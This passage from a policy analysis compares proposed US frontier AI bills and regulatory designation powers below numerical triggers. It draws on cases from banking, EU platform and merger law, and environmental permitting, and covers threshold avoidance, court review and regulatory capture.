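If both sides use all their time, the Secretary decides on day 40 and has five days left to issue a final order. MetLife, by comparison, waited 17 months for a decision. The drawback of this speed is that no court can review a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse, the developer may have lost 45 days of sales and have no way to challenge the reasoning. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same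 facts, which limits the developer's losses.

An order can also cover some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it applies to modified versions of the suspended model and to any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. For example, if the Secretary suspends a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the developer can't avoid the order by using that model to train a smaller one with 2 × 10^25. But the clause on outputs doesn't apply to a small model that the developer finished before the order, and an unrelated company that had trained on the same outputs is bound only if it knowingly works with the developer. The order must also be based on a frontier model, so it can't cover a dangerous small model that has no connection to one.

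### The three proposals before Congress in December

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and there were two other proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could use a lower trigger or create its own designation power.

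The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Both bills rely on independent organisations to assess models.

The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released as a discussion draft on December 2, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce would have an emergency power to block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), companies would get due process,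 and the emergency power would be reserved for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

Hashim and colleagues focus on who tests the models and who can stop them rather than on the numbers that decide which developers each bill covers. Those numbers matter more as the duties get heavier. Under SB 53, a developer just below the compute trigger avoids some paperwork. If the MONITOR Act's licensing began at a fixed number, a developer just below it would avoid the whole approval process and could release its model while competitors above it waited for approval.

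The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Developers would find this limit harder to avoid by keeping models below a particular size, though they could still keep measured growth just under it. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, which gives developers plenty of time to plan training runs around any fixed number in the draft.

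### Changing the number or choosing a developer

When a model below the numerical trigger turns out to be dangerous, a government can lower the trigger for everyone or designate only that model's developer for stricter rules. The EU can do both, while SB 53 leaves changes to the trigger to the legislature and has no designation power.

An invented example compares the costs of lowering the trigger and designating developers individually. Suppose ten developers have models trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Halving the trigger from 10^26 would cover all ten. Writing the new rule would cost $3 million, and each harmless developer it covered would spend $5 million on unnecessary duties. Designating a single developer would cost $4 million in testing and legal work.

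| Dangerous developers out of ten | Cost of halving the trigger | Cost of designating them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48 million | $4 million |
| 5 | $28 million | $20 million |
| 6 | $23 million | $24 million |
| 9 | $8 million | $36 million |

Designating individual developers is less burdensome than lowering the trigger when few of the developers below it are dangerous, but more burdensome when most are. This assumes the regulator can tell which developers are dangerous. If it can't, designation may miss some of them, while a lower trigger would cover them all.

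Changing the threshold usually takes longer than designating an entity. Under the July bill, a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the Under Secretary published the final rule. If drafting and public comment took nine months, about as long as the Council's 2023 guidance took, the change would take 15 months in total. The European Commission designated iPadOS in eight months. A developer that knows the new threshold that far in advance can also plan its next model to fall just below it.

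A general rule is easier to defend as fair, because it treats developers with equally large models alike. A designated developer will ask why the regulator chose it and not a rival, as Microsoft did when the Commission left out Google's cloud service. The July bill is vulnerable to this complaint because the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, could issue an emergency order even if the Under Secretary disagreed. The Council, by contrast, needs a two-thirds vote. The Secretary would, however, have to publish final orders with reasons and send every order to Congress within three days.

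But there are so few frontier developers that a general rule can also single out one company. If only one developer has a model trained with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, lowering the trigger to 8 × 10^25 has much the same effect as designating that developer by name, except that it can only comment on the rule and doesn't get a hearing on its own case.

The 2023 executive order's lower trigger for biological models suggests a compromise. If regulators can identify an especially risky class of models in advance, they can set a lower number for that class without burdening every small developer or choosing among companies.

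### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Some proposals would apply the trigger to the company rather than the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and suggest spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. Its supporters emphasise that its duties depend on the developer's size, and one of them, Representative Scott Franklin, argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

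The main argument for this approach is that many risks come from how a company works. Poor security, careless testing and unsupervised internal use of AI can affect all its models, including ones it never releases. A company also can't leave the tier by replacing one large model with several smaller ones. Total spending includes much of what a compute count misses, such as failed experiments and the cost of generating data. Spending is also harder to keep below a threshold, because a developer can cut a training run by a tenth with little loss of capability, but this may save only a small part of its yearly research budget.

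The same idea could make a designation last longer, because a decision about the company would also cover its later models. The European Commission, by contrast, has to designate each new model separately.

A spending trigger can miss small companies that build dangerous models, unless a regulator can designate them individually. DeepSeek-V3 outscored a Meta model trained with more than ten times as much compute, and it used only about a thirtieth of the compute that the US trigger requires. If training keeps getting cheaper, companies that spend too little to qualify will build more of the dangerous models. Any company that downloads an open model can also retrain it for a small fraction of the original cost.

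Spending is also easier to dispute than compute. The FRONTIER Act prevents one accounting trick by counting costs whether a company deducts them at once or spreads them over several years. But it counts only spending on development, and companies often use the same data centres to train models and to serve customers. A company with $1.5 billion in data centre costs could attribute 60% to serving customers, report $600 million in development spending and stay below the $1 billion threshold.

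A company could also try to divide its revenue and spending among subsidiaries. The July bill adds up the figures of affiliates, but defines an affiliate as an entity linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this might exclude a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. The omission is probably a drafting error, since SB 53 covers both direct and indirect control, but a company near a threshold would have a reason to exploit it.

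The July bill doesn't gain all the benefits of regulating by developer, because even the largest company is outside it until it starts training a model above 10^26 operations. A company that spent $20 billion on AI and kept every model at 9.9 × 10^25 would have no duties under any tier. Congress could prevent this by covering any company that exceeds either the spending threshold or the compute trigger. Covering companies below both would still require a designation power or a lower trigger.

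## How the powers compare on deterrence, predictability, fair procedure and capture

California and New York do not let any official designate an AI developer below their compute triggers. The table compares eight powers, as they stood in early December 2026, that let regulators designate entities below a numerical trigger or without one.

| Power over | Trigger | Decision-maker | Standard | Hearing | Duties begin | Route out | Uses |
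|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nonbanks | None | Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), by two-thirds vote including the Treasury Secretary | Distress or activities could threaten US financial stability | On request, before the final vote | As the Federal Reserve applies its standards | Yearly review; lawsuit | 4 |
| US mid-sized banks | $250 billion in assets | Federal Reserve | Appropriate for financial stability or the bank's own safety | None required for an order | Date in the order or rule | No set procedure | One general rule; no known order for a single bank |
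| Global banks | Score of 130 | Financial Stability Board and national authorities | Exceptional case, based on the damage a failure would do | Left to national law | About 14 months after the yearly list | Yearly scoring | Two additions in 2011; later reductions for banking-union banks |
| EU domestic banks | Score of 350, adjustable | National authority | Importance to the national system | Left to national law | Date the authority sets | Yearly review | Varies by country |
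| US livestock farms | 2,500 large pigs, 700 dairy cows and so on | State, or EPA | Significant contributor of pollutants | Inspection comes first | With the permit | No permit needed without a discharge | No national count |
| US stormwater | Listed kinds of site | State, or EPA | Significant source, or contributes to a water quality violation | Public comment on the Boston draft | With the permit | Depends on the permit | No national count; one decision near Boston covers about 3,500 owners but is not final |
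| EU digital platforms | 45 million end users and 10,000 business users, plus financial figures | European Commission | Meets three conditions despite missing a number | Written reply to preliminary findings | Six months after designation | Change in the facts; lawsuit | 1, with 2 cases pending |
| EU AI models | 10^25 operations | European Commission | Capabilities or impact equivalent to the leading models' | Probably a written reply to a draft | The day the Commission informs the provider | Reassessment request after six months; lawsuit | None announced |

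### What rare use means

If a regulator has designated one company in three years, other companies may be behaving well because they fear designation, or they may not fear it at all because the regulator rarely checks.

The toy model from earlier sections shows why counting designations can't settle this. Suppose there are ten firms for each unit of natural size above the trigger. With C = 100 and k = 1, as before, 100 firms shrink if the regulator has no designation power. If it designates with probability p, 100·√(1 − p) firms shrink, and it designates a share p of them.

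| Probability of designation | Firms that shrink | Designations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 9 or 10 |
| 0.67 | 58 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The number of designations is a poor measure of deterrence. A regulator that designates ten firms may be catching one avoider in ten or nearly all of them. If it designates none, it could be that it never acts, or that it is so certain to act that no firm tries to avoid the trigger. Once the probability that an avoider is designated passes two thirds, raising it further reduces the number of designations, because fewer firms try to avoid the trigger.

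Fewer firms shrink to stay below a trigger when the threat of designation is strong than when it is dormant, so bunching just below the trigger is a sign of a weak threat. On this test, the threat to hog farmers was weak, because farms still clustered just below 2,500 pigs in 2007 although regulators could designate them. The threat to banks that shrink their derivatives every December was weak too. Neither case shows that the power had no effect, because avoidance might have been even greater without it.

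Measuring bunching requires a threshold and plenty of entities near it. FSOC has no threshold, there are few large cloud services, and AI developers rarely publish their training compute. In these cases an agency's own records are better evidence. A regulator whose threat of designation works should have many more records than an inactive one, including a list of companies it examined, notes of meetings, and perhaps a letter in which a company promises to sell a risky business.

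FSOC's records suggest that its power was dormant. Its designations committee went more than four years without meeting because, the Council said, it had no company to consider. It's more plausible that companies weren't worried about designation, or that none was dangerous enough to designate, than that fear had made every dangerous company reform. By one estimate, the process would take six years or more, which makes it less likely that companies feared it.

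Failures below the trigger can show whether there were dangerous companies to find, but only after the damage is done. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is strong evidence against the idea that the Federal Reserve's power over mid-sized banks was quietly working.

The European Commission's record on digital platforms is easier to assess because the Commission must open each investigation with a formal decision. Outsiders know it has investigated three services below the numerical thresholds, but not how many others its staff considered and dropped.

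### A reach below the thresholds without a legal basis

A company below a trigger can at least tell from the statute whether a regulator has a designation power. The European Commission tried to review mergers below the thresholds without a clear power to do so, and lost in the EU's highest court.

Under the EU Merger Regulation, companies must notify the Commission of a merger if their turnover is large enough. Smaller mergers go to national authorities, which have their own thresholds. Turnover thresholds can miss a "killer acquisition", in which an established company buys a young one that has little revenue but might have become a serious competitor.

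In September 2020 Illumina, a US genetic analysis company, announced that it would buy Grail, which was developing blood tests to detect cancer early. Grail had no turnover anywhere in the world, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), so the deal didn't reach the thresholds of the EU or any member state.

Article 22 of the Merger Regulation lets national authorities ask the Commission to examine a merger. After receiving a complaint about the deal, the Commission invited them to do so. France made a request, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined it. None of these countries could have reviewed the deal under its own law.

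The Commission published guidance on this use of Article 22 on March 26, 2021, according to Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm. That was six months after Illumina announced the deal, so the companies couldn't have consulted it when they planned the merger. The Commission later prohibited the merger, ordered Illumina to undo it and imposed a €432 million fine for completing it too early.

The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, sided with the Commission in July 2022. It read Article 22 as a "corrective mechanism" that could apply to any merger with significant effects on competition. On September 3, 2024, the Court of Justice overturned this judgment and annulled the Commission's decisions to examine the merger.

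According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the Court of Justice first looked at the regulation's drafting documents, none of which described Article 22 as a corrective mechanism. It found that the article had two purposes: to help countries without merger control of their own, and to spare companies from parallel reviews in several countries. Neither purpose required the Commission to examine mergers that a country with its own merger law had chosen not to review.

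The court also pointed out that the regulation already has a simplified procedure for revising the thresholds. If harmful mergers fall below them, the EU's legislators should change the thresholds or create a new power. Under the principle of institutional balance, the Commission couldn't do so by reinterpreting an existing power.

The court's last reason was legal certainty. Companies must be able to work out easily whether their merger needs a review, which authority will conduct it and what procedure applies. Under the Commission's interpretation, they would have had to describe each deal informally to every national authority and hope that none objected. Dechert's *Illumina/Grail* reports that the court's adviser, Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, had raised the same problem.

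Three days after the judgment, the Commission withdrew the prohibition, the order to undo the merger and the fine. But the judgment came too late to save the merger, because Illumina had finished separating from Grail in June, according to Ashurst's *Lights on*.

The court objected that legislators had not given the Commission the power it claimed, but did not say that mergers below the thresholds are harmless. In a statement reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission said there was still a need to review mergers that affect competition in Europe, and cited its own 2021 finding that some mergers below the thresholds can do harm.

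This makes *Illumina* a weak argument against the Commission's powers over platforms and AI models, because legislators deliberately wrote both powers into law. It is a better argument against stretching them. For example, the AI Act doesn't make clear whether the Commission can designate a model just because many people use it. If the Commission tried, the provider could cite *Illumina* and argue that legislators should clarify the law first.

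### National call-in powers

Some EU countries have since legislated for mergers below their thresholds, an option the court left open. A call-in power lets a competition authority demand notification of a particular merger that would otherwise be exempt, so it is a designation power that applies to deals instead of companies.

In 2024 Norton Rose Fulbright listed eight EU countries with powers over some mergers below their thresholds: Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. Irish competition official Geoffrey Gray said that by June 2026 nine had call-in powers and another 12 expected to get them (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*).

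Weil's *Catch me if you can* describes how the Commission soon began encouraging countries to call in mergers and then refer them to Brussels. Italy did this with Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an AI startup with negligible revenue. EU Reporter notes that Italian law allows a call-in if a merger may pose "concrete risks for competition" and meets some other conditions. The Commission accepted the referral in October 2024 and found no competition problem.

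Nvidia sued anyway, arguing that Italy used a loosely defined, discretionary power after the fact, and that accepting the referral therefore breached legal certainty, institutional balance and the *Illumina* judgment. It also argues that Italy made the request too late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 January 2025*, 2025).

The Commission has a better case here than it had in *Illumina*, which concerned countries that had no power to review the merger themselves, whereas Italy had that power. Nvidia's best reply is the *Illumina* judgment's passage on legal certainty, since a company can't easily tell in advance whether an authority will see a concrete risk. At the hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia hadn't challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). The General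 Court had apparently not ruled by early December.

The court did rule on another referral. Luxembourg, which had no merger control of its own, had asked the European Commission to examine a purchase by the brewer Brasserie Nationale. The Commission reported that the court rejected the brewer's challenge. This is consistent with *Illumina*, because one of Article 22's original purposes was to help countries without merger control.

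If Nvidia wins on grounds of legal certainty, companies could end up with less of it, because countries could still call in mergers but might not be able to refer them to the Commission. Gray warned that several authorities would then review the same merger at different times.

Call-in powers can also reduce the burden on most companies. Ireland planned to raise its ordinary thresholds in July 2026, and Gray expected this to exempt about half of the roughly 100 mergers notified there each year. If the authority called in one of those 50 each year, the average exempt merger would face a 2% chance of review, and the other 49 would need no filing. The real chance may be lower, since Gray said that nearly every country with the power, apart from Italy, had called in only one merger.

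A legislature that adds a designation power could make a similar trade-off for AI developers or banks. It could raise the automatic trigger, sparing many harmless entities from the stricter tier, and rely on individual decisions for the few below the trigger that still look dangerous. This works only if the regulator actively looks for them.

### Reasons, files and deadlines

Judges in both the US and the EU have overturned designations because the regulator explained them badly. MetLife won its case partly because FSOC had not followed its own guidance. In June 2026 the General Court annulled the Commission's 2023 designation of Meta for Facebook Marketplace. The Commission had already lifted that designation in 2025 when the number of business users fell.

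The dates in *Judgment of the General Court* (General Court of the European Union, 2026) show how little time the Commission had. Meta submitted its notification on July 3, 2023, and the Commission sent its preliminary view on July 26. Five days later, Meta limited how many listings each Marketplace user could publish. Meta answered the preliminary view on August 3, and the Commission designated it on September 5.

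The limit on Marketplace listings removed the feature that the Commission had used to tell business users from ordinary ones, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026). The General Court rejected the Commission's view that it could rely on data from the previous three years alone, because a decision must reflect the facts on the day the regulator adopts it. The court also found the Commission's reasons too hypothetical and incomplete to show that businesses could still use Marketplace to sell to consumers.

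This seems to help companies that change a service at the last minute to escape designation, though the court didn't hold that such a change must succeed. The Commission could have explained why the change made little difference, or asked whether it was a prohibited attempt to avoid the thresholds. Desmarais and Hajdari (2026) point out in *EU court partially sides with Meta* that the Commission can designate Marketplace again if its user numbers recover.

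The court upheld Meta's designation for Messenger in the same judgment. It held that Meta's arguments were not strong enough to require a market investigation, the longer procedure that the Commission must use for services below the thresholds. The court also found that the Commission had respected Meta's rights of defence.

This is a sensible way to match procedure to discretion. The Commission can move quickly when a service is above the thresholds, because the numbers are most of the evidence it needs. For a service below them, it has to build a case, and the company gets preliminary findings and more time. By contrast, the Federal Reserve's power over mid-sized banks is among the broadest of the eight, yet the statute requires no hearing before an order.

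Companies' access to the evidence also differs. The Digital Markets Act lets a company under investigation see the Commission's file, apart from confidential material, and the Commission's guidelines offer the same access to AI providers who try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. FSOC must explain why it proposes to designate a company, but the Dodd-Frank Act doesn't give the company a right to see the file. An explanation lets a company answer the regulator's argument, but seeing the file also lets it find evidence that the regulator left out.

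Even a good procedure can take too long to spare a company the burden of complying. Meta had to comply for Marketplace from March 2024 until the Commission lifted the designation in April 2025, and the judgment came more than a year after that. The case still mattered legally, because lifting a designation only ends it from that point on, while annulling it cancels it from the start and may support a claim for damages. MetLife got its judgment in 15 months, while Meta's took 33. A lawsuit as slow as Meta's would outlast an AI model if the model were on sale for only 18 months.

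### Court review after *Loper Bright*

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves which reading of an ambiguous statute is best. Since the *Chevron* decision of 1984, judges had generally accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable.

The decision didn't change the "arbitrary and capricious" test, and judges still defer to agencies on facts and policy. The Supreme Court also accepted that Congress can deliberately give an agency discretion, for example by using the word "appropriate". A judge must then check that the agency has stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned sensibly.

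Judges therefore now have the final say on who is eligible for FSOC designation and what the Council must consider. If another insurer argued that its foreign business doesn't count as financial, or that the Dodd-Frank Act requires a cost-benefit analysis, a judge would not have to defer to the Council's view. But a judge should still defer to a well-reasoned finding that the insurer's collapse could damage the financial system.

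The Federal Reserve faces less risk from the courts, since section 401 lets it impose standards it considers "appropriate" on mid-sized banks. The power over livestock farms probably falls in between. Judges could decide for themselves what a "significant contributor of pollutants" means, but would probably defer to an inspector's finding about how much manure reaches a particular creek.

The Council has also weakened its own position by requiring cost-benefit analysis, dropping the requirement and then proposing to restore it. *Loper Bright* allows judges to give respectful weight to an agency's interpretation, particularly if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it.

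*Loper Bright* may give companies some predictability. If an appeals court held that the Dodd-Frank Act requires the Council to weigh costs, a later Council couldn't abandon the requirement by rewriting its guidance. *Loper Bright* also brings the US system closer to the EU's. EU courts already decide questions of law for themselves, as the Commission's loss in *Illumina* showed, but they give the Commission some discretion over complex economic and technical assessments.

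### How to recognise capture

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This happens mostly because firms have enough at stake to get involved and individual members of the public do not. Suppose designating an insurer would cost it $150 million a year and save the public an average of $1 billion a year, or $10 for each of 100 million households. The insurer will hire lawyers and former officials to oppose it, while hardly any household will write a letter.

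Rivals can have concentrated interests too, as Google does in the cloud cases, so capture can also lead to an unjustified designation.

Proving capture takes more than showing that a decision helped a company. Daniel Carpenter argues in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which he edited with David Moss, that a researcher has to define the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have caused the move. Claims that capture explains a designation decision usually fail at the first step, because experts honestly disagree about how dangerous a company is.

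Decisions not to designate are the hardest to assess. FSOC made no designations for years under both parties, and the inspectors general found no problem with its efforts. Michigan's long reluctance to require permits even from large livestock farms looks more suspicious, since the state gave in only after legal pressure from the EPA, but it may have sincerely believed that voluntary good practice would work.

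Changes in standards are easier to study because agencies publish them. FSOC's standard for designation became harder to meet in 2019 and easier in 2023, and would become harder again under the 2026 proposal. If the financial industry had simply captured FSOC, the standard would probably have moved in the industry's favour and stayed there. The reversals followed changes of administration, which suggests that they reflect the two parties' disagreement about regulation. Companies could still be influencing the result by supporting the party that agrees with them.

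AIG's case is more troubling because the Council released it so soon after a change of government, although the company had also shrunk. A fair test would be to apply the Council's 2017 reasoning to AIG as it was in 2013. If AIG would have qualified for release even then, the change in the Council's analysis mattered more than the change in the company.

The yearly score reductions for banks in the European banking union are probably the clearest departure from a published rule. But regulators from competing countries agreed to them and the formula is public, so the reductions look more like a diplomatic bargain than the result of quiet lobbying by one bank.

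None of these cases would meet Carpenter's standard on the public evidence, but they suggest what evidence to collect. Dissents help, because the members who voted against releasing AIG had seen the same confidential material as the majority. It would also help to have a record of which companies met the regulator, what they asked for and what they got.

### Making the powers work better

Published criteria are the most common remedy for unpredictability. They help companies plan and give courts a standard for reviewing the regulator's decisions. They also expose the regulator to legal challenge, as when MetLife used FSOC's own guidance against it in court. Regulators may respond by publishing as little as possible. The European Commission has postponed work on its criteria for AI models, so providers have to guess what the criteria will be.

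A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing worked examples instead of a complete formula. The Commission could describe three or four imaginary AI models below 10^25 operations and explain which it would designate and why. Providers would learn how it weighs capability against reach, and the Commission could still handle unexpected cases. When it closes a case without designating anyone, it should also publish a short explanation with confidential details removed.

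Outside petitions reduce the risk that a regulator will ignore a problem, especially if petitioners can sue over a refusal. The Boston stormwater petitions got the EPA to act on rivers whose pollution it had known about for years. But competitors can also file petitions, and a small agency could spend all its time answering weak ones. Requiring petitioners to submit evidence and disclose any commercial interest would partly address these problems.

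Expert alerts should produce fewer weak cases, since a majority of the AI Act's scientific panel must agree to each one. But the Commission can ignore them. Requiring it to publish a reasoned answer within, say, 60 days would leave the decision with the Commission but make inaction visible. This seems the cheapest way to improve the AI Act's power, since the panel already exists.

Deadlines for regulators matter only if missing them has consequences. The EPA had 90 days to answer the first Boston petition and took 40 months. If the law let a case lapse at the deadline, companies would benefit from causing delay, and a captured regulator could drop a case by waiting. If the law instead placed the company in the tier automatically, it might punish a harmless company for the regulator's slowness. Congress chose this harsher approach for some banks rescued in the financial crisis, which stay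 in the stricter tier unless they win an appeal. For most companies, a right to ask a court to order a decision would be fairer.

The Marketplace case shows the risk of very short deadlines. The Commission had 36 days between Meta's change to the service and its own decision, and gave reasons that failed in court. A short extension when a company changes its product during the procedure would protect the regulator as much as the company.

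Reporting duties below the trigger give a regulator the information it needs to find candidates for designation, as the EU's documentation rules do for most general-purpose AI models. A reporting threshold also gives entities a reason to stay below it, but fewer will do so because filing a report costs much less than complying with the stricter tier. Reports are more reliable when the regulator can compare them with independent records, as the French payroll data showed.

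Requiring companies to report mergers is of limited use if the regulator has no power to act on the information. The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned mergers with other digital companies. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that, after *Illumina*, the Commission may still be unable to review a merger reported this way unless a member state has its own power to review it.

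Expiry is the most drastic remedy, because it makes the regulator justify a designation again after a fixed period. It would suit AI models well because the AI Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, so a decision can become outdated within a year. Expiry would also keep a forgotten designation from burdening a company that had become harmless.

Expiry would have a different effect at FSOC, where votes decide the outcome. Six of the nine members who voted had to support AIG's release. If the designation had expired and needed the same two-thirds majority to continue, four members could have released AIG by voting against renewal. A new administration could then empty the tier by letting designations expire. A safer version would let a designation expire only after the regulator had published a review of the company, so that it couldn't release a company without explaining why.
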